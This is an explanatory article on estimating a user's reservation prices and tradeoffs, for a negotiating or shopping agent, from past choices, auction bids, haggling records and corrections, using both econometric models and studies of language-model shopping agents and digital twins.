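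A simplified version shows how the borrowing works. Suppose free cancellation is worth $15 to the average traveller, with a standard deviation of $10 between travellers, and treat each past choice as a noisy reading of one traveller's value with a standard deviation of $30. After n choices, the best estimate is

estimate = w × (average of the traveller's own readings) + (1 − w) × $15

where w = 10² / (10² + 30²/n), which simplifies to n / (n + 9).

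A traveller whose plans often fall through might pay $35 for free cancellation. About one traveller in forty values it that highly.

| Choices on record | Weight on the traveller's own choices | Average estimate for a traveller whose true value is $35 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | $20 |
| 9 | 1/2 | $25 |
| 27 | 3/4 | $30 |

After three choices, the agent would typically turn down free cancellation for an extra $25, although this traveller would be $10 better off with it. Someone who never cancels has the opposite problem and pays for a right they don't want.

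With three choices per traveller, borrowing cuts the typical error across all travellers from about $17 to $9. Even the $35 traveller does slightly better with borrowing at that stage, with a typical error of $16. But their estimate is almost always too low, whereas an estimate from their own choices alone would be too high about as often as too low. By nine choices, they would do slightly better without borrowing. Borrowing makes estimates worse for people with unusual tastes and enough history to show it, and the agent can't easily tell them apart from ordinary users whose few records happen to look strange.

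The choice of comparison group also matters. An analyst can adjust the estimate for the $35 traveller towards those for other people with unpredictable jobs, instead of those for everyone, if the agent knows about the job and the people in that group resemble each other.

### What a purchase history is worth

Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, measured how much money this kind of estimate is worth to a seller. They built a hierarchical choice model of household purchases, used it to choose a coupon for each household, and compared the gain in net revenue with the gain from giving every household the same coupon. They varied how much the seller knew about each household.

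Observing a single purchase raised the gain to 1.5 times that of the blanket coupon, and a fairly short purchase history raised it to 2.5 times. The first purchase is informative because the model already accounts for how tastes vary in the population, so even one choice of an expensive brand over a cheap one changes the estimate of a household's tastes.

These figures are somewhat circular because, as Smith and colleagues point out, this approach uses the same demand model to choose the coupons and to predict their profits. If the model is wrong about how households respond to price, the profit forecast will be wrong in the same way.

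Smith and colleagues judged pricing policies by households' actual purchases of mayonnaise. For each policy, they used only the shopping trips on which the store's price happened to match the price the policy would have set. They gave more weight to trips at rare prices, so a trip at a price that appears a quarter of the time counts four times. The scoring does not use the demand model, so it can compare very different models fairly.

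Hierarchical models raised profit by 13% to 16.7% over a blanket coupon. Results from machine learning methods, including neural networks and classification trees, ranged from a 30.7% loss to a 14.9% gain, depending on the method and the data used. These percentages measure total profit, so they aren't comparable with the multiples from 1996. In both studies, purchase histories improved profits a lot and demographic details improved them very little, which is evidence against guessing a new user's tradeoffs from their age or income.

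Smith and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its prices earned. In the survey of chocolate buyers, models with similar errors also led to different profits. Someone building a negotiating agent should probably test how good its deals are for users, as well as how often it predicts their choices. Neither coupon study shows how good the deals were for households, because both measure the seller's profit and neither had households' true tradeoffs to check against.

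### Whether any stable preferences fit the record

In the logit model, every surprising choice is due to chance. Other researchers test whether a person's purchases could have come from any stable utility function, without assuming a formula for it. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, trace this idea to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 that economists could study rational choice using only observable data.

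The basic idea is that if someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they have revealed that they like A at least as much. If B was strictly cheaper, they must like A more, since they could have bought B and had money left over. Two purchases can be enough to produce a contradiction:

| | Coffee | Tea | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
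| January | $10 | $5 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | $25 | $20 |
| February | $5 | $10 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | $25 | $20 |

In January, a shopper chose one basket of goods over another that was $5 cheaper, so they preferred the first basket. In February, they chose the second basket even though the first was cheaper, so they preferred the second. No stable utility function can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

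Contradictions can also run through a longer chain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules these out as well. It requires that if a chain of purchases ranks A at least as high as C, the shopper never bought C when A was strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem shows that a continuous utility function in which more is always better can explain a set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

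The hotel guest could fail a similar test by paying $120 for a refundable room when the non-refundable rate is $100 and, on another trip, taking the $100 rate when the refundable one is only $110. To explain both choices, a fixed value for free cancellation would have to be at least $20 and at most $10. The logit model allows for both, and with coefficients of −0.04 and 0.6 their joint probability is about one in five.

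*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures how serious a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. A trader could buy January's basket at February's prices for $20 and sell it to the coffee and tea shopper in January for $25, then do the same with February's basket at January's prices. The trader's profit is $10, or 20% of the $50 the shopper spends.

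Echenique and colleagues applied this to the food purchases of 494 American households over two years from June 1991. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, and all but one did so in a pair of purchases like the one in the table. The violations were mostly small and infrequent. The average household that violated GARP had a money pump cost of about 6% of its food spending, or $12.80 on a monthly bill of $213. The typical household had two or three contradictory pairs out of a possible 325.

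Some of these may not be contradictions. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not which coupons were available to each household, and a shopper with a coupon could pay less than the recorded price. When they allowed for errors as large as the usual coupon discount, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. This is limited evidence of consistency, because their statistical test tends to miss real violations. When they simulated households that spent at random on the same budgets, only three or four out of 494 broke the rule, so following it would have proved little in this dataset.

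Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, used data that could better distinguish real shoppers from random ones. They studied 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Only 15.5% of the customers had no contradictions in their choices. The researchers scored the rest with Afriat's efficiency index, which measures how much a shopper's budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A score of 1 means no contradictions, and the coffee and tea shopper would score 0.8. The average across all 1,055 customers was 0.946.

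Chen and colleagues compared the consistency of each shopper's choices with that of 10,000 shuffled versions of their purchase history, in which monthly budgets stayed the same but each split between meat and vegetables moved to a different month. Only about 23% of shoppers were significantly more consistent than their shuffled histories, compared with 77% when the same people chose between risky investments in an experiment.

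Part of the gap may come from how the researchers had to measure prices. For meat, they used the average shelf price per kilogram of whatever meat the shopper bought that month. Someone who switches from chicken to steak therefore appears to face a higher price for meat, and this change in what they eat can look like an inconsistency in their choices.

Consistency in one area also poorly predicted consistency in others. Shoppers' scores in the supermarket had essentially no correlation with their scores in the experiment. Correlations between food categories ran from −0.05 to 0.17, and those between pairs of years from 0.11 to 0.19. An agent that finds its user's grocery shopping consistent therefore has little reason to expect their hotel bookings to be more consistent. It would have to test the hotel choices, and a user who books a few rooms a year gives it few chances to find a contradiction.

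## What earlier bids, offers and deals add

A shop customer can only accept or refuse the listed price, so each visit gives at most one bound on their limit. People who bid or haggle also name their own prices, so a single session can bound their limit from both sides. Suppose a hotel lists a room at $165. The guest offers $110, the hotel asks for $150, the guest offers $130, the hotel comes down to $140, and the guest walks away. If the guest was bargaining sensibly, their limit that day was between $130 and $140. Two bookings and two refusals at fixed prices only narrowed it to between $125 and $150.

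But people name prices partly to influence the other side. The guest may have told the hotel that $130 was their final offer when they would have paid $138, and they surely didn't open with the most they would pay. They may also have walked away because they were tired of haggling. An agent reading old offers has to decide which parts of this behaviour it can rely on.

### Two rules for reading bids

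In an English auction, bidders offer increasing prices until only one bidder remains. In the standard model, each bidder holds down a button as the price rises and releases it when the price reaches what the item is worth to them. The price at which a losing bidder drops out is therefore their exact limit. In real auctions, bidders call out prices when they like, often in jumps, and someone may never bid at all if the price passes their limit before they do.

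*Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) replaces the button-auction model with two modest assumptions. Bidders don't bid more than they are willing to pay, and they don't let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. A bidder's limit is therefore at least their highest bid. A losing bidder's limit is at most the winning bid plus the minimum increment, the least they would have had to bid to stay in.

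Suppose the hotel guest has bid in three auctions for comparable rooms, each with a minimum increment of $5:

| Auction | Guest's highest bid | Winning bid | Guest's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $150, from a rival | $120 to $155 |
| 2 | $130 | $140, from a rival | $130 to $145 |
| 3 | $128 | $128, from the guest | $128 or more |

The two rules fit all three records if the guest had the same limit each time, somewhere between $130 and $145. An agent that relied on the button model would instead have read $120 and $130 as two exact limits and concluded that the guest's limit had changed.

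The width of the interval depends largely on the rivals' bids. If a rival had paid $400 in the second auction, that auction would have given a useless ceiling of $405. If a rival had jumped straight from $90 to $140, the guest might never have bid $130.

Haile and Tamer studied the spread of values across all bidders, which an agent could use as a starting point for a new user. For example, across a large number of three-bidder auctions, the second-highest bid might have a median of $140 and the winning bid a median of $150. If bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, the middle value of the three is as likely to be above the population's median as below it. The second-highest bid can't exceed that middle value, and the winning bid plus $5 can't be less than it. The median bidder's value is therefore between $140 and $155.

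These bounds shrink to the exact answer if people bid as in the button model. Otherwise, estimates that assume the button model can fall outside the bounds. Independence is still a strong requirement, because a flaw that every bidder notices lowers all their values together. *Incomplete English auction models with heterogeneity* (Chesher and Rosen, 2017) keeps the two bidding rules but drops this requirement.

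### Where the rules fail online

Haile and Tamer applied their method to US Forest Service timber auctions, where the bidders were in the room until the end. They warn that the second rule can fail online. When an auction closes at a fixed time, a rival can place a winning bid too late for anyone to respond. Online auctions can also last for days, and a bidder may not think it worth logging in again. A guest who would have paid $170 could lose at $140 for either reason, and an agent using the rule would wrongly record a ceiling of $145.

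A winning bid can also be an unreliable floor on what the user would pay elsewhere. In *The Bidder's Curse*, Lee and Malmendier (2007) used eBay auctions to identify overbidding, meaning bidding more than the buyer would pay for the item outside the auction. They point out that even a few overbidders matter because auctions systematically pick them as winners. An agent may trust these bids too much, since a price the user both named and paid looks like the most solid evidence in the file.

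*Willingness to pay and competition in online auctions* (Chan, Kadiyali and Park, 2007) applies the same two rules to consumers. It splits willingness to pay into a part that depends on the product's features and a part that depends on the auction environment. An agent negotiating with a hotel would need only the product part, so it should probably give less weight to a price its user offered in the last minute of a bidding war.

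### Accepted, countered and abandoned offers

The best evidence on haggling comes from eBay's Best Offer feature. A seller lists an item at a fixed price and invites offers. The buyer can pay that price or offer less, and the seller can accept, decline or counter. During the period of the main studies, each side could make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) describes the bargaining over more than 25 million listings.

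Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, adapted the auction rules to these exchanges. They assume that a buyer never offers or accepts a price above their value and never quits when the seller is asking for less than it. Their "value" already subtracts whatever the buyer could get elsewhere, so it corresponds to a reservation price. Applied to the hotel guest, the rules give:

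| Event | The guest's limit |
|---|---|
| The guest accepts $140 | At least $140 |
| The guest offers $130 | At least $130 |
| The guest walks away from $140 | At most $140 |
| The guest answers $150 with an offer of $130 | At least $130, and possibly above $150 |
| The hotel accepts the guest's $130, or walks away from it | At least $130, with no new ceiling |

An agent could easily misread a counteroffer. A guest who counters $150 with $130 has declined $150 for the moment, but may only be trying for a better price. If the agent records this as a final refusal, it assumes a maximum price that the guest never set. The agent also needs to know who proposed each price, because a price it proposed itself doesn't show what the guest would have offered.

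The list price also sets a ceiling on the buyer's limit, because an eBay buyer can pay it at any time, even after talks fail. If the hotel's listed rate stays available in the same way, the guest's limit is at most $165.

These rules often leave a wide interval for the buyer's limit. Freyberger and Larsen analysed 12,012 negotiations over 36 products from 2012 and 2013. About 30% ended in a sale, at 84% of the list price on average. In the rest, the buyer's best offer averaged 64% of the list price and the seller's lowest price averaged 98%. For an item listed at $200, those averages put the buyer's limit between about $128 and $196 if the buyer quit, and between about $128 and $200 if the seller did. The hotel haggle at the start of this section was unusually informative because both sides moved so far.

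One way to narrow the interval is to assume that people who open with higher prices always have higher limits. Freyberger and Larsen tested assumptions like this by checking whether the resulting lower bound exceeded the upper one, which would be impossible if the assumption were true. For sellers, this strict version failed for all 36 products. One likely reason is that the data omit things both parties can see, such as a cracked screen in a photograph. A looser version, in which a higher opening price only makes a higher limit more likely, held up much better. An agent can therefore use a user's opening offers as evidence of their limit, but it shouldn't assume that a higher opening offer always means a higher limit.

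The researchers could also check their bounds against instructions that some sellers had secretly given eBay, to accept every offer above one price and decline every offer below another. For the most popular phone in the sample, 363 negotiations involved sellers who had set both prices. The researchers did not use these prices to calculate the bounds, but the bounds were consistent with them except where the calculation relied on the strict assumption about sellers. This is encouraging, although wide bounds are fairly easy to satisfy.

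Freyberger and Larsen also estimate that, for the median product, at least 37% of negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller did still ended without a deal. A failed negotiation therefore shows, at most, that the user's limit was below the seller's last asking price, not that it was below the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

On eBay, an offer expires if the other side doesn't respond within 48 hours, so a buyer who missed an email leaves the same record as one who walked away. A buyer or seller may also be negotiating with someone else at the same time, which can change their limit partway through. Freyberger and Larsen dropped 54% of the negotiations in their original data for this reason. A personal agent can handle this better if it has access to all of its user's negotiations.

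### Habits that look like limits

The amounts people offer also follow conventions. Backus, Blake and colleagues found that bargainers like to split the difference between the two latest offers. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in seven settings, including used cars, auto rickshaw rides and international tariffs. The hotel guest's $130 is exactly halfway between their own $110 and the hotel's $150. If they had opened at $100, the same habit would have led them to offer $125. Both offers are valid floors, but the $5 difference between them is not evidence of how much the guest would pay.

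Concessions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that when one side makes a larger concession, the other tends to do the same. A user who gave way quickly in an earlier deal may have been responding to a generous seller. An agent that recorded them as a soft bargainer would concede too fast against a stubborn seller.

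On eBay, offers that split the difference are also more likely to succeed than slightly more generous ones, which Backus and Tadelis find particularly puzzling. If people sometimes turn down a better price because it doesn't look like a fair compromise, the rule that nobody quits below their limit may not always hold either.

Backus and Tadelis found that for items listed under $50, buyers were relatively more likely to pay the asking price than to make an offer, which suggests that haggling takes some time and effort however low the price. A user who paid full price for a $30 lamp may have thought that saving $4 wasn't worth the effort, so the agent should be slow to conclude that they don't care about price.

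A user's past list prices can hint at their preferences as a seller. Sellers who listed at multiples of $100 received first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers at nearby prices, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis interpret the round number as a signal that the seller will take less. A past listing at $200 instead of $198 is therefore a small hint that the user wanted a quick sale.

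### Learning from deals the user changed

An agent can get better evidence if it shows the user a finished deal and records what they change. Suppose it has negotiated a refundable room at $139, and the user switches to the non-refundable one at $128. Free cancellation was therefore worth at most $11 to them on that trip, less than the $15 the agent had estimated from earlier choices. This evidence is better because both options are on record, the user had a reason to choose carefully, and there was no opponent to bluff.

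An experiment at the University of Southampton, published in 2022, tested agents that learn in roughly this way, although they negotiated over privacy rather than purchases. The 132 participants, all students, could share five kinds of data from their own phones (contacts, text messages, photos, browsing history and the list of installed apps) in return for points, which determined a cash payment of £5 to £10. To make the choices feel real, the researchers told participants that any shared data would appear on a public website, although none was published.

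The agent bargained with a simulated company. It proposed a set of permissions, and the company offered points in return. The offer was partly random but rose with the number of permissions. The agent could request quotes for other sets, at a cost each time, before showing the user its best deal. The user could accept it, switch individual permissions on or off and pay 10 points for a new quote, or go back to any earlier offer. Each participant did this eight times.

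To decide when to stop requesting quotes, the agent gave each untried set an index z, defined by

expected value of max(Y − z, 0) = cost of a quote

where Y is the score the deal might turn out to have. If Y is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 and a quote costs 0.1, then 0.5 × (0.7 − z) = 0.1 and z = 0.5. The agent tried the set with the highest index first and stopped once its best deal so far scored higher than every remaining index. This is the best possible strategy if the scores are right, so everything depended on learning what the user cared about.

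The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × contacts + w₂ × messages + … + w₆ × reward

Each permission counts as 1 if the user shares that data and 0 if they don't, and the reward is a fraction of the maximum. Suppose the agent proposes sharing contacts and messages for 28 points out of 100. The user switches messages off, gets a quote of 15 points, and accepts. They could still have gone back to the 28 points, so the agent infers that the new deal scores at least as high:

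w₁ + 0.15w₆ ≥ w₁ + w₂ + 0.28w₆

This simplifies to w₂ ≤ −0.13w₆. Keeping messages private is worth at least 13 points to this user.

People aren't always consistent, however. If the same user later shares their messages for an extra 5 points, no set of weights satisfies both inequalities. The agent therefore looks for the weights that minimise the sum of the squared violations. From these two choices alone, it would estimate that the user values keeping their messages private at 9 points.

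The researchers built two agents. The personal agent started with weights from other participants' choices, then added each user's own corrections, which replaced any older evidence that conflicted with them. The type-based agent used three short survey questions to classify each user as a "fundamentalist", a "pragmatist" or "unconcerned", and applied weights learned from earlier participants of that type. After each negotiation, it reclassified the user based on whether they had granted under a third, one to two thirds, or over two thirds of the permissions.

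Each agent served 33 participants. Another 33 negotiated by hand from random starting settings, and the last 33 could only accept or decline a fixed offer. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of the five permission settings that the user left unchanged.

| Source of the proposed settings | Accuracy in the first negotiation | Average accuracy over eight |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 55% | 61% |
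| Personal agent | 56% | 59% |
| Type-based agent | 53% | 65% |

All three began at about the same level. The type-based agent soon performed best. The personal agent lagged on average but kept improving, and by the seventh negotiation it had overtaken both the type-based agent and the random settings. As in the free cancellation example, information from other people helped most while the user's own history was short.

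The type-based agent was modestly accurate, getting about 3.3 of five settings right on average, compared with 3.0 for settings chosen at random. Random settings should match a user's wishes only half the time, or 2.5 out of five, so the score of 3.0 suggests that people often left the proposed settings unchanged. The participants didn't know that an agent was involved, so they weren't deferring to it, but changing a setting took effort and lost them 10 points. Someone who mildly dislikes sharing their list of apps might not give up 10 points to change that setting. An agent should therefore give more weight to a correction than to an unchanged proposal.

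### More deals, and the same share of regrets

Participants who could negotiate granted permissions over 2.5 times as often as those who could only accept or decline. This was also true of people who negotiated by hand, so most of the increase probably came from being able to adjust the deal. Someone who objects to sharing their messages can remove that one permission instead of rejecting the whole offer.

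After each deal, the app showed participants samples of what they had shared and asked whether they were happy with the decision or regretted it. They regretted about 16% of the permissions they had granted, and this rate did not differ significantly between the groups. With 33 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The app also asked within minutes of the deal, before anyone had experienced the consequences.

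Spending could follow the same pattern. A shopper who can drop an unwanted warranty or choose slower delivery may complete purchases they would otherwise have abandoned. This is uncertain, though, because the participants were being paid for their data rather than buying something. Also, anyone who finished with fewer than 500 points still got the £5 minimum, which weakened the incentive to bargain carefully.

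Even if the result carried over, a constant regret rate would still mean more regretted spending as purchases increase. Someone who makes 100 purchases at $50 each and regrets 16% of them has spent $800 on purchases they regret. At 250 purchases, the figure is $2,000. They also have 210 purchases they are happy with instead of 84, so they may well be better off overall, but you can't tell from the regret rate alone.

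## How language models read preferences from a history

The methods described so far need structured records with a price, an answer and ideally a list of the options. But much of what an agent knows about its user is ordinary text. Suppose the hotel guest books a room for $125 and later tells a chatbot that they would have paid more for somewhere quieter. A discrete choice model can't use that remark until someone turns it into a number. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read the booking and the remark together.

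### From records to an offer

A language model normally has no lasting memory of a user. Each time it runs, it works from its context, which is the text that the surrounding software gives it. To get a purchase history into the context, an agent typically goes through these steps:

1. The software collects the user's orders, searches and chats.
2. It rewrites events as text, such as "booked a double room for $125".
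3. It searches this text for passages relevant to the current task, or has a language model summarise everything as a short profile.
4. It places the passages or the profile in the context, along with the user's request and the available products or offers.
5. The language model picks a product, or accepts, refuses or counters an offer.

In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the early steps in detail for the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They collected more than 120 types of user behaviour over a month and grouped the events into shopping tasks that each ended in a purchase. The average task had 162 events spread over about four sessions. A language model then rewrote the events as a conversation. For example, comparing three products became a request to see their differences. Annotators checked 500 of the resulting decision points and passed 94.2% of them.

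Next, another model read each conversation and wrote a list of criteria, each with a weight. It used them to score two possible answers from a shopping agent:

score = w₁ × (score on criterion 1) + w₂ × (score on criterion 2) + …

The model writes down weights that seem to suit the user's history, and the researchers discard the cases in which the higher-scoring answer disagrees with what the user did next. The result looks like the utility functions in earlier sections, but nobody fits the weights to the user's choices as in a logit model. Many sets of weights would pass the researchers' check, so a weight of 0.3 on price can't be used to calculate a dollar value for anything. The scores were still useful for training a shopping agent, which was their purpose. In a two-week test on Taobao, an agent trained this way raised user satisfaction by 2.3 percentage points.

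Sun and colleagues note that a platform's logs show what users did but rarely why. They trained their model to put a user's current explicit requirements ahead of anything it infers from past behavior that conflicts with them. A negotiating agent could use the same rule. If a guest says "up to $160 tonight", the agent shouldn't lower that limit because of their old bookings.

Agents that work over several sessions often keep written notes. In an example from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an agent shops for a cake and its decorations over six sessions. It writes the cake's flavour in a notes file during the first session and reads the file at the start of each later one, because its context no longer contains the earlier conversation. If the note were wrong, the agent would have nothing else to correct it with.

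### How a past price becomes a budget

The user may have typed a price limit, or ordinary code may have calculated it, for example by taking the highest price in the order history. A language model may also generate the limit itself, either in the summary or while deciding on an offer, in which case there is no formula to inspect.

Here is how a summary could go wrong for the hotel guest:

| Stage | Text |
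|---|---|
| Booking record | Double room, $125, paid by guest |
| Note | Guest booked a room for $125 |
| Profile | Usually pays about $125 for a room |
| Context for tonight's negotiation | Hotel budget: $125 |

Each rewrite looks harmless, but together they turn a minimum estimate of the guest's limit into a maximum. An agent with this profile would turn down a room at $135 that the guest might have gladly taken. If the summary leaves out that the employer paid in the fifth record, the agent could make the opposite mistake and accept a price higher than the guest would pay.

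The sequence is invented, but it suggests an easy precaution. The note could read "paid $125 of own money, so limit was at least $125 that night" and link to the original record.

### Finding preferences in old conversations

In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find and use preferences from earlier sessions. They built 1,000 shopping tasks from about 1.3 million real products on the shopping site Lazada. For each task, a language model wrote a conversation in which the user revealed some tastes, and the researchers hid it among unrelated chats. Histories averaged 56 sessions. Half the tasks asked for one product, and the other half asked for several that fit a budget and met the terms of a voucher.

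The agent could search its memory for short excerpts, open a full conversation, search for products and open a product's details. The researchers separated searching from opening because an excerpt can mislead. For example, an excerpt that mentions a $140 hotel room might leave out the next line, which mentions the employer.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested without extra training, found 74% of the relevant preferences and completed 64.5% of the tasks (75% of the single-product tasks and 54% of the others). When the researchers gave it the right conversations directly, it completed 79%. Poor use of memory therefore accounts for about 14 percentage points of its failures, and most of the rest came from mistakes in the shopping itself, such as recommending products without checking their details.

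One of the memory errors was "preference hallucination", in which the agent acts on a preference the user never expressed. The agent usually consulted its memory only in the first few turns, so an early mistake misdirected all its later searches. The success rate rose from 64.5% to 70% when a simulated user said which kinds of preference were wrong or missing, without giving the right answers.

Stronger models have replaced GPT-5 since its release in 2025, so the types of error it made are more informative than its error rates. The test also has little bearing on price limits, because the tastes came from conversations instead of purchases, and the request stated the budget when a task had one.

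### Training on real purchases

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese site JD.com. Their method, LOFA, gives the model a user profile containing general information, recent preferences and a shopping memory. It then trains the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model practised on 6,303 sessions that had ended in a purchase. It ranked the available products and earned a reward that depended on where it put the product the user had bought. If that product was in position r, the reward was

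reward = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

The score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 below tenth. The second stage used people's replies to recommendations, such as complaints or new requirements. A copy of the model that also received the reply as input scored the original model's answer word by word, and the original was trained to answer more as the copy would have.

In sessions held back for testing, the trained model ranked the purchased product first 42% of the time, up from 27%, and in its top ten 89% of the time, up from 61%. The second stage mainly improved how well the model dealt with users' objections. The share it resolved rose from about 55% to 60%, as judged by another language model.

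A language model classified about two thirds of the 8,249 usable user replies as stating a requirement that the agent could have inferred from the user's profile, the context or common sense. This suggests that better inference could save users a lot of typing. However, the model classified each reply after seeing it, and many requirements look obvious in hindsight.

LOFA does not learn price limits. A model that correctly predicts a $125 booking gets the same reward whether the guest would have paid at most $126 or $200. The first stage also leaves out every session that ended without a purchase, although refusals could have helped show the guest's limit.

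### Requirements that can bend

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated shoppers whose profiles were partly hidden. The profiles separate hard, soft and negotiable requirements. For example, a hotel guest's $150 limit might be the most their employer will reimburse, or they might pay more for a better location. Refusing a $160 room looks the same in both cases, but an agent should bargain quite differently in each.

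A language model played each shopper and gradually revealed or changed their requirements over up to 30 replies from the agent. Another model judged whether the conversation reached a sound purchase decision. GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of sessions, the best result for a general model. The researchers' own agent reached 82%. It kept an explicit list that covered requirements, confirmed preferences and rejected products. Without the component that maintained this list, its success rate fell to 61%.

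Tracking the shopper's needs also seemed to matter more than asking good clarifying questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, agents scored 0.98 for this tracking in ordinary sessions but only 0.23 in sessions the shopper abandoned. Their scores for clarifying questions fell much less, from 1.43 to 1.25. The judge read each conversation to the end, so knowing that the shopper had left may have influenced these scores.

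In this test, the agent learns hidden limits from what the shopper says. An agent that reads only receipts could not directly tell a hard limit from a negotiable one.

### Learning from five choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied inference from choices alone. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then saw which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user gave each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always chose the flight with the highest weighted score. There were 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one with a weight of 0 for every feature.

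Because there are only 624 possible users, a program can calculate the best possible inference exactly. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives, and starts by treating all the users as equally likely. Suppose the user picks a nonstop flight for $750 over slower ones for $370 and $100. Someone who cared only about a low price would have taken the $100 flight, so the program rules out that user and every other user who would have chosen differently. If 200 possible users remain, each has a probability of 1/200. The program recommends the flight with the highest average score across them and repeats the process after the next choice.

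The researchers measured how often each assistant could predict the user's choice among new flights. Random guessing would get 33%.

| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Language models without special training | 36–45% | 37–58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Models trained on the correct answers | 43–50% | 53–62% |
| Models trained on the exact program's guesses | 55–57% | 68–76% |
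| Exact program | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models barely improved after the first choice. Neither instructions to reason step by step nor extending the test to 30 rounds helped much. Training on the exact program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round often depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, while the program's guess reflects the evidence so far.

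The skill also carried over to other products. Accuracy rose from 36–41% to 59–66% on hotels, which weren't in the training data, and from 43–59% to 69–73% on a simulated shopping site with real products.

With 500 human users, the untrained models did well from the start but still didn't learn. Qiu and colleagues attribute the strong start to people's predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the models as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a decent first guess about a stranger, but it would be wrong for the traveller who values free cancellation at $35.

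These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers leave open whether newer models that reason at length would benefit from the same training. The task also limits what an agent could learn about money. The user had to choose one of the three flights, so the agent could not learn a price at which they would rather stay at home. With only five possible weights, any two nonzero weights are either equal in size or differ by a factor of two, so they measure tradeoffs very coarsely.

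### Predicting one person from hundreds of answers

A digital twin is a language model that is given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for about two and a half hours each, on topics including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They held back each person's answers to 88 of the 500 questions and gave a language model the rest.

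The twins predicted the missing answers with an average accuracy of 71.7% over 17 tasks. When the same people answered the questions again a few weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time. Toubia and colleagues therefore put the twins' accuracy at about 88% of the human benchmark. But random guessing scored 59.2%, so the twins closed only about 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

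One task is close to a test of reservation prices. Participants said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a randomly chosen price. The twins' average demand fell as the price rose, as expected, except that they responded oddly to free products. This is encouraging for someone forecasting sales, but less so for an agent with one user. If 50 out of 100 people would buy a kettle at $40 and the twins say yes for the other 50, they predict total sales correctly despite being wrong about every person.

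The survey also can't show how close a twin comes to a person's actual limit. Each participant saw each product at a single price, and the repeat survey used the same price, so there is only one bound per person and product. None of the studies in this section scored a language model against an individual's known reservation price. The chocolate survey by Jin and colleagues would suit such a test because its participants stated their limits.

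In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of the twins. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to politics, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' predictions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with a language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
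| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here depends on the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict which people will give higher answers than others. Compared with demographic details alone, the full survey improved correlation but barely improved accuracy.

Both measures matter for a price limit. Suppose two guests have limits of $120 and $140. A model that predicts $130 for both is off by $10 each time and doesn't distinguish between them. A model that predicts $130 and $150 ranks them correctly but is still off by $10 each time, and an agent that spent up to those figures would exceed both guests' limits.

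The twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to the model's answers without personal information than to the person's own. A hierarchical model relies less on the average as a person's records accumulate, but the twins stayed near the generic response even with hundreds of the person's answers, which is a problem for users with unusual tastes. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't solve this, and the best version of the twins reached a correlation of only 0.23.

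A shopping agent might do better, since past hotel bookings are more relevant to the next hotel than a personality test is. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) uses data closer to what companies hold. It builds twins from existing household surveys on subjects such as employment, family and household equipment.

Both twin projects also tried replacing the full answers with a summary. In the 2025 survey, this lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long worked roughly as well as the full text. So a summary may lose little accuracy on average, but it can still omit a fact that is decisive in a particular case, such as who paid for a room.

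### Dividing the work

Language models have the biggest advantage over a logit or hierarchical model when a user has few records. They can make a sensible guess about a new user, use what they have learned about flights to predict hotel choices, and interpret a request such as "only ones that can be delivered today". A logit model needs an analyst to define each feature, and it needs enough choices to estimate each feature's coefficient.

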